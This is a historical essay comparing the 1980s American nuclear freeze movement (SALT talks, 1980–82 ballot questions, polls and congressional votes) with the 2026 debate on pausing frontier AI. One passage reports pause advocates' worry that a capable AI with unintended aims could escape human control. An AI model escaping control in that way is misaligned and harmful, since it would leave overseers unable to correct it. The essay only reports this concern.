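# The 1980s nuclear freeze movement as a precedent for the party politics of pausing AI

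## Nuclear arms control before 1980 and the idea of pausing AI

The nuclear freeze movement was an American campaign of the early 1980s for an agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union would together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It grew out of a proposal by the defence researcher Randall Forsberg. Large majorities supported a freeze in polls and ballot questions, and the Democratic Party included it in its 1984 platform. Ronald Reagan, the Republican president, who had campaigned against the freeze, won re-election that autumn, and the movement faded. Three years later he signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles.

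In 2026 Americans are arguing about whether to pause the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The nuclear freeze is an obvious precedent, since it also asked a country to stop building something that a rival was building. But it is an awkward one, because the Democrats took up the freeze and lost the 1984 presidential election to Ronald Reagan, who then cut nuclear weapons. That outcome is less surprising given how the parties had handled nuclear weapons before the freeze.

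### The arms race and the SALT agreements

Strategic nuclear weapons are those with the range to strike the other side's homeland. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both had them on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, in such numbers that neither could hope to strike first without being struck in return. Over the decade, the number of missiles mattered less and less relative to what each one carried. Engineers had learned to fit a single missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRV), which are warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. A country could now triple its warheads without building a new silo. Missile defences also encouraged countries to put more warheads on each missile. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator, noted in a speech in the Congressional Record that the original purpose of MIRV was to get through a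 large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming missiles.

The State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972* covers the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks from the first days of Richard Nixon's presidency to congressional approval in the autumn of 1972. Nixon, a Republican, signed two agreements in Moscow that May. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The five-year Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new land-based missile launchers and capped the number of launchers on submarines.

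SALT I already contained a partial freeze. It did not limit the number of warheads per missile or technical improvements to offensive weapons, according to the history on the SRMSC site, which is devoted to an anti-missile complex in North Dakota. Muskie called the agreements "a sound beginning" but complained in the same speech that the Senate was taking them up just after a procurement bill that continued the offensive build-up.

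The gap had a technical cause, which Muskie explained in another speech in the Congressional Record. Each country could count the other's launchers with its own surveillance but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. Once MIRVed missiles were in their silos, only on-site inspectors could have checked a limit on them. Flight tests were visible from a distance, so both sides could have verified a ban on testing without inspectors. That opportunity ended when the United States began deploying MIRVed missiles in 1970.

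Nixon, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, two Republicans and a Democrat, all tried to move from the Interim Agreement to a formal treaty on strategic arms, according to a State Department release carried by History News Network (2013). Carter signed that treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It gave each side the same ceiling of 2,400 strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250, with a lower cap on those that could carry several warheads. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, 67 if all are present, and the Democrats held 58 seats. SALT II was already in difficulty when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which was never held.

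### Where the parties stood

In 1970, fourteen years before the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, a Republican freeze resolution reached the Senate floor. The Congressional Record (1970) for 9 April records Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, announcing his party's support for Senate Resolution 211, "the handiwork" of the Republicans John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky and Edward Brooke of Massachusetts. The resolution called for a mutual, verified halt to new offensive and defensive strategic weapons, and for an end to test flights of re-entry vehicles. Mansfield stressed the word "mutually". His party's policy committee also promised to back Nixon if he proposed such a freeze at the talks in Vienna. Mansfield and the acting Republican leader, Robert Griffin, did argue that morning about whether the Democrats were playing politics, but over the price of a first-class stamp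 rather than the freeze.

The Senate passed the nonbinding resolution. A week later, senators voted 79 to 0 to authorise $17.5 million for the government's arms control agency, according to *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 371* in Voteview, a database of roll calls. But when Cooper tried in August to strike $322.2 million for additional ABM sites from a bill, he lost 47 to 52, according to Voteview. Republicans held only 43 seats, so at least nine of the votes for the sites came from outside the party, even though a Republican president wanted them and Cooper, who led the opposition, was a Republican himself.

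Both parties had hawks and doves throughout the decade. The Interim Agreement had left the Soviet Union with more launchers, and Henry Jackson, a Democrat, got Congress to ask that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement negotiated by presidents of either party. This put him at odds with Nixon as much as with Carter.

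The pattern is less clear among voters. In *The Politics of Failure*, an MIT doctoral dissertation, Graham (1989) compared more than 500 surveys taken between 1938 and 1988 with the government's decisions on four arms control initiatives, including SALT I and SALT II. He found that opinion on arms control was stable overall but split increasingly along party and demographic lines after the Vietnam War. He did not think these splits explained why arms control had done so poorly.

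He also found that most people paid little attention to arms control. Around seven in ten Americans had heard of the ABM system by 1969, when the *New York Times* was covering the debate over it heavily. But in the mid-1960s only 5 percent knew that the planned interceptors would themselves carry nuclear warheads, and the share with detailed knowledge of the system never rose above 8 percent, even after the newspaper coverage grew. Very few had heard of the SALT I negotiations. As late as 1985, only about a third of the public knew that an ABM treaty existed. Vietnam had taken up what attention people had for foreign affairs, and later the economy drew their attention instead.

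The ABM case also suggests that politicians' behaviour can be a poor guide to public opinion. Nearly half the Senate voted to cut the programme in 1970, but in surveys from the 1960s only 5 to 25 percent of the public opposed building such a system. The comparison is imperfect because the survey questions were about having a defence at all, while Cooper's amendment was about extra sites. Many people also accepted the argument that the United States needed its own system to push the Soviet Union into negotiating, an argument Reagan later used effectively. Graham explains such mismatches by arguing that government leaders mostly mistake the views of the politically active, who are less than a tenth of the population, for the views of everybody.

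### Freezes, reductions and bans

A freeze stops a country from adding to its arsenal but leaves existing weapons in place. A reduction cuts the arsenal, and a ban eliminates the weapons or forbids building them in the first place. Any of these can be bilateral, binding both rivals, or unilateral, taken by one alone. If country A has 1,000 missiles and country B has 1,500, a bilateral freeze would let both keep their missiles but add no more.

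| Policy | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral freeze | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Each side cuts by half | 500 | 750 |
| Both go down to a ceiling of 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Bilateral ban | 0 | 0 |
| A stops alone; B adds 100 a year for five years | 1,000 | 2,000 |

This table illustrates most of the disputes over the freeze. A politician in A can object that a bilateral freeze makes B's lead of 500 permanent. A supporter will answer that 1,000 missiles deter as well as 1,500 do, and that the gap may grow without an agreement. The common ceiling is easier to defend in A because B gives up 600 missiles and A only 100, but B may never sign it for the same reason. People can also disagree about what to count, because a side with fewer missiles can have more warheads or bombers. In her proposal, Forsberg assumed that the two superpowers were roughly equal, which her opponents disputed.

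The distinction between unilateral and bilateral restraint is not always clear. One Senate resolution of the period, printed in the Congressional Record, asked the president to propose an immediate suspension of underground nuclear tests, to last as long as the Soviet Union also abstained. Such an offer needs no treaty and lapses as soon as the other side tests, but it requires some way of detecting those tests.

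### What it would mean to pause AI

An AI pause is a halt to developing more capable frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models of the day). It may last for a fixed time, such as the six months requested in a 2023 open letter, or until developers meet certain conditions. A pause is the AI proposal most similar to the nuclear freeze, because existing models stay in use but nobody builds more capable ones. A slowdown only lowers the pace of development, for instance by requiring longer testing between models. A ban on superintelligence forbids AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It could in principle allow weaker systems to be developed, but developers may not know beforehand whether a new system will be superintelligent.

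A data-centre moratorium is a legal halt to building the computing sites where companies train and run AI. A company could still train better models in its existing data centres or build new ones where the law does not apply. A moratorium also appeals to people who have no view on superintelligence but object to having a large site nearby that uses a great deal of electricity and water. Someone who votes for a moratorium does not necessarily support a pause, so it would be a mistake to add the two groups together.

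Those who ask for a pause in 2026 argue mainly that the abilities of AI systems are growing faster than anyone's means of checking what the systems will do. They believe that a sufficiently capable system with aims its makers did not intend could escape human control, with consequences up to human extinction. They worry most about the use of AI to build better AI, because it could leave less time to notice a mistake, though some are more concerned about cyberattacks, biological weapons or the loss of jobs. They want governments to act because a company that stops alone gives the lead to its competitors, and a country that stops alone may give it to China. Opponents reply that a pause would delay benefits, in medicine for example, and that no one knows how to verify that a rival has stopped.

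### How a cause acquires a party

Few voters work out a position on warhead limits or the training of AI models from first principles. One common account in political science is that voters follow elite cues, meaning that they notice which side their party's leaders are on and move towards it. A president gives the strongest cue. When he opposes a proposal, his own voters learn that people like them oppose it, and the other party's leaders have a reason to adopt it. A cause's supporters can also be a cue. If the most prominent ones are groups that voters already associate with the left, for example, the cause can look left-wing before any politician has spoken on it, whatever the proposal contains.

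Graham's surveys are evidence against the idea that opinions on nuclear weapons trickle down from the policy elite, through the quarter or more of the public that pays attention, to everyone else. He looked for this pattern and did not find it. In his account, people respond to events as the media report them and are fairly resistant to pressure from policymakers. The clearest example is that most of the public believed from 1945 into the 1980s that a defence against nuclear missiles was feasible, while most independent scientists in the field said it was not.

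This does not rule out elite cues, because cues can divide people by party without changing overall support. Suppose two parties are the same size and 60 percent of each favours a treaty, and then a president attacks it. If support falls to 40 percent among his voters and rises to 80 percent among his opponents', national support is still 60 percent. Graham reports stable overall opinion and widening party splits for the years after Vietnam. Cues of this kind would produce that pattern, but the pattern does not show that they did. Cues also have to reach people to have any effect, and those on SALT I can hardly have done so.

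The share of voters who agree with a proposal is separate from its salience, the weight it carries when they choose whom to vote for. On Graham's scale, which measures only the share who agree, support below 50 percent rarely influences decisions, and a popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 percent at some risk to himself. From 60 percent upwards, opinion tends to prevail even over powerful parts of the bureaucracy, and at 70 percent opponents stop resisting. He adds that much depends on how well the competing activists understand public opinion and address it. The freeze would be a hard test of the upper end of this scale. A voter may tell a pollster that she favours a freeze and then choose a president on inflation or taxes, and a politician who expects this can oppose her on the freeze without losing her vote. Public support also has to be distinguished from votes in Congress,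 where a senator can support a non-binding resolution in April and vote to fund the missiles in August.

Two questions remain about both the nuclear and AI cases. The first is how a policy of restraint that began with supporters in both parties becomes one party's cause. The second is whether that change stops the policy or only determines which president signs it.

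## The freeze proposal and the ballot questions of 1980 to 1982

### Forsberg's Call

Randall Forsberg's freeze proposal revised what peace groups were already asking for. In 1979 several of them, including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, were campaigning for the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. That December Forsberg told the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an anti-nuclear organisation, that most Americans would agree with the groups if they asked both superpowers to stop. Wittner, who interviewed her twenty years later, adds that she had earlier wanted to pair the freeze with a campaign for nonintervention but dropped that idea for the speech.

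Her institute and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It proposed ending testing, which would keep both sides from proving new designs; production, which would keep them from making more of the old ones; and deployment, which would keep weapons already built from entering service. The movement's wording, quoted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, extended the halt to missiles and to aircraft "designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons". The freeze would not have covered a fighter that could carry a nuclear bomb but mostly had other uses.

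Forsberg had reasons beyond popularity for making the freeze bilateral. She assumed the two sides were roughly equal, so a halt by both would leave neither behind, and she presented it as a first step towards deep cuts.

Many peace activists had spent the 1970s opposing one weapon at a time. The National Academies describe Forsberg's proposal as a comprehensive freeze on all nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles. The practical argument for a comprehensive freeze is that governments tend to replace a weapon they have lost. When Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, he fitted older bombers with cruise missiles instead. SALT I had similarly left room for extra warheads. A campaign against one American weapon was also unilateral, because the Soviet Union had no B-1 to give up in return. The disadvantage of a comprehensive freeze is that someone has to verify all of it, including at the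 factories.

Forsberg and the peace activist George Sommaripa also drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace organisations and then major interest groups, then educate the wider public, and only at the end enter electoral politics. This order makes sense if people take cues from a proposal's supporters. They have less reason to connect a proposal with a party if they first hear of it from their church or professional association than from a candidate. But the timetable also put the electoral stage in 1984, when a president who opposed the freeze ran for re-election.

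### The 1980 vote in western Massachusetts

According to Wittner, supporters in western Massachusetts dismayed the movement's leaders by getting a freeze question onto the November 1980 ballot instead of waiting for the last stage. Local activists, including Randy Kehler and Frances Crowe, then campaigned hard to avoid losing the first test.

The question was advisory. Voters in three state senate districts decided whether to instruct their senator to support a resolution asking the president to propose a mutual moratorium to the Soviet Union, "immediately halting" the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The resolution would also ask Congress to move the money to civilian use. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *1980* returns give these results:

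| District | Yes | No | Yes, as a share of yes and no | Blank, as a share of all ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Hampshire | 41,190 | 22,665 | 64.5% | 11.0% |
| Berkshire | 33,319 | 22,783 | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Hampden | 20,570 | 20,195 | 50.5% | 24.8% |
| All three | 95,079 | 65,643 | 59.2% | 17.5% |

The familiar figure of 59 percent is therefore right, although the question came within 400 votes of losing in Hampden. College towns account for little of the margin. Amherst voted 76 percent in favour, but without Amherst and Northampton the total would still have been 57 percent. Wittner's count of 59 towns in favour out of 62 is slightly too high, because the question lost in five places. One was Rowe, in the Franklin and Hampshire district. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's returns record the other defeats in Becket and Otis, in Berkshire, and in Wilbraham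 and Springfield, in Hampden.

By one account, Reagan carried these same districts that day, but the returns for the freeze question list no presidential votes, so they can't confirm it. Even if he did, the result doesn't show how many of his voters supported the freeze, though some surely did. Reagan carried Massachusetts as a whole with about 42 percent of the vote, in a three-way race with Carter and the independent John Anderson. If he did about as well in the west of the state, the 58 percent who voted for somebody else could have supplied nearly all of the freeze's 59 percent.

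### The ten statewide questions of 1982

By the spring of 1982 the idea had spread well beyond Massachusetts. In March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, and by midyear the campaign was established in three-quarters of congressional districts, according to Wittner.

The freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it that autumn. Wisconsin voted on 14 September, and nine more states voted on 2 November, when eight approved it. Published counts differ because some leave out Wisconsin. The Harvard Crimson (1982) reported on election day that Massachusetts and eight other states had a question on the ballot, and the Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* also counted nine, with only Arizona against. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, counted the states that approved one. Wittner and Macmillan both give ten.

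The District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted as well. By Wittner's count, the freeze lost in only three of these localities. The Monitor names two places that rejected it, the rural counties of Izard and Stone in Arkansas. Jagoda's lower figure of 29 local approvals appeared two days after the election, so he may have written before all the results were in.

The state returns come from the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *1982* figures, the North Dakota Legislature's *Limits on Nuclear Weapons*, the Montana Secretary of State's *1906-Current Historical Ballot Initiatives and Referenda*, and Ballotpedia entries, including *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*.

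| State | Yes | For and against | Main request in the wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 75.8% | 641,514 to 205,018 | Work vigorously to negotiate a mutual moratorium and reduction | Ballotpedia |
| Massachusetts | 73.7% | 1,323,791 to 471,993 | The same | Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth |
| New Jersey | 66.0% | 1,250,468 to 643,780 | Immediate agreement to a mutual halt; savings to human needs and tax reduction | Ballotpedia |
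| Oregon | 61.6% | 623,089 to 387,907 | Both countries to halt immediately | Ballotpedia |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | 169,660 to 119,453 | Immediate, mutual freeze on production and deployment | Ballotpedia |
| North Dakota | 58.4% | 139,089 to 98,882 | Immediate, mutual end to testing, production and deployment | North Dakota Legislature |
| Montana | 57.4% | 168,594 to 125,092 | No MX missiles in Montana; no new nuclear weapons in any nation | Montana Secretary of State |
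| Michigan | 56.6% | 1,585,809 to 1,216,172 | Both countries to halt; funds to civilian use | Ballotpedia |
| California | 52.3% | 3,871,345 to 3,528,463 | Both countries to halt immediately | Ballotpedia |
| Arizona | 45.1% | 273,146 to 331,985 | A letter from the governor urging a halt by both countries; a "Peace Sunday" | Ballotpedia |

Together the ten states cast about 10.0 million votes for these measures and 7.1 million against, or 58 percent in favour. California cast 43 percent of all those votes, and the other nine states voted 63 percent in favour. Neither percentage is a reliable national estimate, because none of the ten states was in the South, where the campaign was weakest.

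Macmillan puts the share of American voters with a freeze question on their ballot at 30 percent, and Wittner puts it at about a third. Roughly 65 million Americans voted in November 1982, and a quarter of them, 16.3 million, voted yes or no on a statewide freeze question. Counting local questions and voters who left the question blank brings the share closer to 30 percent, so a third is probably a little high.

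These measures were all advisory and at most obliged a state official to send a message to Washington, so a voter could support one without giving anything up. This was especially true in Wisconsin and Massachusetts, where the measures called for vigorous negotiation towards a moratorium and reduction, "with appropriate verification", which voters who trusted Reagan to negotiate could also support.

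Montana's measure was the least like Forsberg's proposal. It opposed both basing the new MX missile in the state and the testing, development or deployment of nuclear weapons "by any nation", but had no provision for negotiation or verification. Opponents had a better case in Montana than elsewhere for treating the measure as unilateral, since Montanans could keep missiles out of their state but had no say over Soviet ones. At a 1983 hearing, a supporter claimed that the measure had won in 87 of the state's 100 House districts, according to a record held by the Montana Judicial Branch.

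The Arizona defeat is hard to interpret because the ballot title did not mention nuclear weapons. It described an initiative requiring the governor to write "a specified communication" and making the last Sunday in May Peace Sunday. Voters who had not followed the campaign would not have known what the letter would contain, and they could reasonably have voted against it and the new observance. Arizona was also a conservative state, and the measure might have lost even with a clearer title.

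The freeze won in California by about 343,000 votes out of 7.4 million, its narrowest victory. Voters there had probably heard the most opposition, because California was Reagan's home state and he had gone there in July to argue against the freeze. However, one state's result is not enough to separate the effect of his campaigning from that of California's own politics.

### What the polls measured

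Wittner reports that five polls taken in 1983 found an average of 72 percent for the freeze and 20 percent against, almost the same as in six polls taken in 1982. Macmillan cites a 1982 poll in which 57 percent favoured an "immediate" freeze. The two figures need not conflict, because a person can want both superpowers to stop once they have negotiated an agreement that each can check, and still not want the United States to stop now. That view is harder to express when the question asks about an "immediate" freeze, and some people may have taken the word to mean that their own country would go first. Macmillan does not name the pollster or give the full question, so this explanation is tentative.

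Ballot wording can explain only part of the difference in support between states. In the two states where the wording was about negotiating, 74 percent of the combined vote was in favour, compared with 56 percent in the five states where it included "immediate" or "immediately". But Michigan's wording asked both countries to halt without using either word, and only 57 percent voted in favour. Some of the gap must also come from differences between the states, because Oregon and California voted on almost the same sentence and their results were nine points apart.

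Berkshire is a better comparison, because the same 32 cities and towns voted twice. Support rose from 59.4 percent in 1980, when the question said "immediately halting", to 69.4 percent in 1982, when it used the milder Massachusetts wording. That rise is about what one would expect if the wording mattered a good deal. But the campaign had also had two years to persuade people, and different people turn out in a midterm election, so the wording can't explain all of it.

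Polls also differ from ballots in counting people who take neither side. Without that 8 percent, support in the 1983 polls was 78 percent, compared with 58 percent in the ten states' votes. One plausible reason for a gap of that size is that a ballot campaign presents the other side's arguments, which a poll question usually doesn't.

Neither Wittner's averages nor Macmillan's figure shows how people responded when a question mentioned Soviet cheating or a Soviet advantage. Montana offers the closest thing to a test, because the state sent every registered voter a pamphlet with the arguments on both sides. In the Montana Secretary of State's *Voter Information Pamphlet* (1982), opponents raised both worries. They argued that Soviet forces had already shifted the balance of power, that a unilateral freeze would signal weakness, and that Communists treated arms treaties as a way to continue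 their struggle against the West. Supporters replied that neither side had a substantial margin of superiority and that their measure applied to every country with nuclear weapons. The measure passed with 57 percent of the vote. This suggests that most voters supported it despite the objections, but many voters never open such a pamphlet, and it is impossible to know what the vote would have been without it.

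The averages also don't show how Republicans and Democrats answered separately. If the parties were of equal size, 72 percent overall could mean 72 percent in each party, or 90 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. A majority of Republicans would favour a freeze in both cases, but a Republican president who opposed it would have much more potential support within his party in the second.

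### The coalition

The campaign's leaders tried to keep it from looking like a peace movement. At its first national conference, in March 1981, they chose a strategy aimed at the political mainstream, and they later turned down offers of space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis. Their choice of coordinator, Randy Kehler, was riskier. He was a skilled consensus-builder, as Wittner notes, but he had also spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, and opponents could use his record to present the freeze as the anti-war left under a new name.

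The churches gave the campaign its broadest support. Wittner writes that the Roman Catholic Church and all the other major American religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations backed a freeze. The Catholic bishops, however, wanted the substance of the freeze without joining the Freeze campaign. In their 1983 pastoral letter, which Macmillan reprints in part, they supported "immediate, bilateral verifiable agreements" under which neither superpower would test, build or field new kinds of nuclear weapon. In the next sentence, they warned readers not to identify this recommendation with any specific political initiative.

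The letter also went further than the Call in some ways. The bishops asked for deep cuts in both arsenals, starting with weapons that threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, and for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. They presented the issue as a moral question about weapons that kill indiscriminately, which gave Catholics of either party a reason to care that did not depend on their view of Reagan.

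Professional bodies, including the American Nurses Association and the American Association of School Administrators, also endorsed the freeze. By November 1983, so had more than 370 city councils, one or both houses of 23 state legislatures, and 25 national unions. The unions' support was a real gain for the campaign because labour had been rather hawkish during the Cold War. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, endorsed the freeze in October 1983, the same month it endorsed Walter Mondale, the eventual Democratic nominee. Its support brought in many working-class voters but also tied the freeze to one of the Democratic Party's closest allies.

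The rally in New York on 12 June 1982 was the largest political demonstration the country had seen. Macmillan puts the crowd in Central Park at 750,000 and Wittner at nearly a million. Either figure is far more than pacifist groups could have gathered from their own members. The rally's theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". Reagan was by then cutting social programmes while raising military spending, so the second half of the slogan set the rally against his domestic policy as well. The 1980 Massachusetts question and the 1982 Michigan one would also have moved weapons money to civilian use. New Jersey's drafters more shrewdly offered the savings to both human needs and tax reduction, and their question won in every county in the state.

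### How far the freeze crossed party lines

The best evidence of Republican support for the freeze in 1982 is where it won. Reagan had carried nine of the ten states in 1980, all but Rhode Island, and eight of those nine approved a freeze measure two years later. A state can back both Reagan and the freeze even if few individual voters do, as the Massachusetts result showed, but in strongly Republican states the overlap has to be large. Reagan took 64 percent of the vote in North Dakota in 1980, and 58 percent voted for the freeze there in 1982. If the same people had voted both times, at least 22 percent of them must have supported both, or about a third of Reagan's voters. The true share was probably higher, because that minimum assumes that everyone who had voted against Reagan also voted for the freeze. Turnout was lower in 1982, so this estimate is rough.

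This is good evidence that the freeze had support from voters in both parties, at least as an advisory question that had little practical effect. The organised movement was less balanced between the parties. Its churches had members in both, but its founders came from the peace movement, and its largest rally combined the freeze with a demand for spending that Democrats wanted.

The freeze had one prominent Republican champion among politicians, Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon, who sponsored a Senate resolution with the Democrat Edward Kennedy. Barry Goldwater, the Arizona senator and 1964 presidential candidate, was close to the freeze position on new missiles, which he opposed building because he thought the country had enough. But he prefaced his argument by insisting that he was "not one of those freeze-the-nukes nuts".

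## The freeze resolution in Congress, 1982 and 1983

Hatfield's interest in a freeze predated the Freeze campaign. During the Senate's deliberations on SALT II in 1979, he introduced an amendment under which both superpowers would stop deploying strategic weapons. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, this amendment inspired Kehler to organise the first ballot questions in western Massachusetts. Activists therefore took the idea partly from a Republican senator before bringing it back to Congress.

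### Two kinds of freeze

Hatfield and Kennedy introduced their resolution in March 1982. It repeated the demand in Forsberg's Call and asked for the halt to begin immediately. That month Jackson, the Democrat who had insisted on equal numbers after SALT I, joined the Republican John Warner of Virginia in proposing a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". Kennedy and Hatfield wanted both countries to stop where they were and then negotiate cuts, while Jackson and Warner wanted the cuts first, which would let both countries keep building until they agreed on them.

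The White House helped draft the Jackson-Warner resolution, and Reagan endorsed it at a televised press conference on 31 March. According to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, it had 61 sponsors in the Senate and 103 in the House, while Kennedy and Hatfield's freeze resolution had 20 supporters in the Senate. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least eight of the 61 senators were not Republicans.

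The two camps disagreed mainly about who was ahead. Supporters of an immediate freeze believed that the two arsenals were roughly equal. Reagan claimed that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would preserve. *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for members of Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), partly supported both sides: the United States had more warheads and more accurate land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union had more launchers and missiles that could lift heavier loads. An immediate freeze would also have halted Reagan's plans for new bombers, submarines and the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads. Under Jackson and Warner's resolution, he could build all of them while he negotiated. Kennedy called this "voodoo arms control, which says you must have more in order to have less".

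Lowenthal and Freedman noticed that Reagan's endorsement had changed the argument. He and his critics now both favoured something called a freeze but disagreed about the order of the steps, so a Republican who followed the president could tell constituents that he supported a freeze too.

### The two-vote defeat

In June, the Republican-controlled Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 12 to 5 for a resolution that praised Reagan's proposal for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), his replacement for SALT, and did not mention a freeze. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) called this a victory for the president. But the resolution also asked the United States not to undercut the SALT agreements, and a Judiciary subcommittee reported in September that this request was an unconstitutional use of congressional power.

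Two weeks after the Senate committee's vote, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 28 to 8. It urged the START negotiators to agree on a mutual, verifiable freeze and then on reductions. It also called for prompt approval of SALT II, if the United States could verify it adequately.

When the resolution reached the House floor on 5 August, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute that kept the word "freeze" but put the reductions first. It also reaffirmed a law against accepting lower force levels than the Soviet Union's. Reagan wrote to the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee asking for help passing it, and the White House called or wrote to almost every wavering member. The House adopted the substitute by 204 to 202, so one changed vote would have defeated it in a tie.

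A "yea" on Broomfield's substitute was a vote against the immediate freeze, which makes the record easy to misread. The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. At least 69 of the members who voted for the amended resolution had not voted for the substitute. They presumably preferred a weak resolution to none.

The substitute was useful to members with difficult races. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* called a New York contest between two sitting congressmen the clearest test of the movement's strength. Benjamin Gilman, a Republican who had sided with Reagan, won that race in November against Peter Peyser, a Democrat endorsed by local freeze groups. During the campaign, Gilman could point to his own work on the arms race. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* records that he had added a passage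 to Broomfield's substitute that called the consequences of a continued arms race "unacceptable" and asked for the highest priority for START.

### Passage in the House and defeat in the Senate

Democrats gained 26 House seats in the 1982 midterms, and freeze supporters tried again in the new Congress. In March 1983 the House rejected attempts to exempt Reagan's build-up from the freeze and to make the freeze optional, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. Opponents then offered so many amendments that the leadership postponed the final vote. The House passed the resolution on 4 May by 278 to 149. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* puts the debate at more than 40 hours over seven weeks.

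By then members had changed the resolution a good deal. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* still begins with an "immediate, mutual, and verifiable freeze", but the two governments were to decide when and how to achieve it. Until both countries had ratified an agreement, the United States could modernise its weapons and deploy new ones. It could also go ahead with the missiles it had promised its NATO allies in 1979. With these changes, the resolution would have had no immediate effect on Reagan's programme.

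Other amendments would have weakened the freeze even after both countries had signed it. Each country could have replaced its weapons one for one with others of the same type, so production lines would have stayed open. Lowenthal and Freedman had already warned that production was harder to monitor than deployment or full flight tests, and inspectors would now also have had to distinguish replacement missiles from additional ones. But the protection for aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons changed little in the campaign's proposal, which had covered only aircraft designed mainly for nuclear use.

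According to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, the most important late change would have cancelled a freeze if reductions did not follow within a specified time. Forsberg had always presented the freeze as a step towards cuts, so a supporter could accept a deadline in principle. But the deadline gave a government that wanted to resume building weapons a reason to let the reduction talks fail. The change also restored part of Jackson and Warner's case, because a freeze could no longer last without cuts.

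Both sides claimed victory. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), the president welcomed an amendment on reductions by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, but called the resolution ambiguous and inconsistent and refused to support it. He had a point about the inconsistency, since the resolution asked for an immediate freeze but protected the deployment of new missiles in the meantime, and so could satisfy people who wanted quite different things.

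The freeze gained 76 votes between August 1982 and May 1983. The Democrats' 26 extra seats can account for at most about a third of that increase. Some of the rest came from better attendance, since 427 members voted the second time, up from 406 the first. The remainder must have come from members who had changed their minds or found the new wording easier to support, but we can't tell from the totals how many were in each group.

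The Senate never passed a freeze. On 31 October 1983 Kennedy tried to add one to a bill raising the limit on federal debt. Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican, moved to table the amendment, which means to set it aside without a direct vote on its merits. Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* gives the result as 58 to 40 for Dole's motion. Senators could have voted with him simply because they thought a debt bill was the wrong place for nuclear policy. Still, ten of the 58 would have had to change sides to defeat the motion.

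### How the parties divided

| Vote | For the freeze | Against | Share for | Limit on the party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, June 1982 | 28 | 8 | 78% | At least 47% of Republicans in favour |
| House, August 1982 | 202 | 204 | 50% | At least 12 Democrats against |
| House, May 1983 | 278 | 149 | 65% | At least 10 Republicans in favour |
| Senate, October 1983 | 40 | 58 | 41% | At least 3 Democrats against |

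These totals combine Democrats and Republicans, so they don't show the exact gap between the parties. But together with the number of seats each party held and a few press reports, they limit what that gap could have been.

The committee vote is the most informative of the four. Seven Republicans voted for the freeze, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*, so the other 21 of the 28 votes in favour came from Democrats. If all eight opponents were Republicans, the freeze had the support of every Democrat who voted and 7 of 15 Republicans (47 percent), a gap between the parties of 53 points. Any Democrat among the opponents would make the gap smaller. The newspaper gave the total as 26 to 9 instead, which would put Republican support at 7 of 16 (44 percent) or higher. On either count, at least a large minority of the committee's Republicans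 defied a president who had spoken against the freeze twelve weeks earlier.

The August total shows only that at least a dozen Democrats voted for Broomfield's substitute, since it received 204 votes and Republicans held about 192 seats. One of those Democrats was presumably Samuel Stratton of New York, whom Reagan thanked as an author of the resolution. Some Democrats, particularly in the South, had reason to be nervous about the freeze. A Texas congressman told The Christian Science Monitor that, in his region, only a vote to raise taxes would hurt a member more than a vote for the freeze.

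In May 1983 Democrats held about 267 seats, so at least ten of the 278 votes for the freeze came from Republicans. NZPA-Reuter described the opponents as mainly Republican. If that means at least 75 of the 149 opponents were Republicans, then at most 92 of about 167 Republicans (55 percent) voted for the freeze. At most 74 of about 260 Democrats voted against it, so at least 72 percent were in favour. Support was therefore at least 16 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the gap could have been as large as 89 points if almost every opponent was a Republican.

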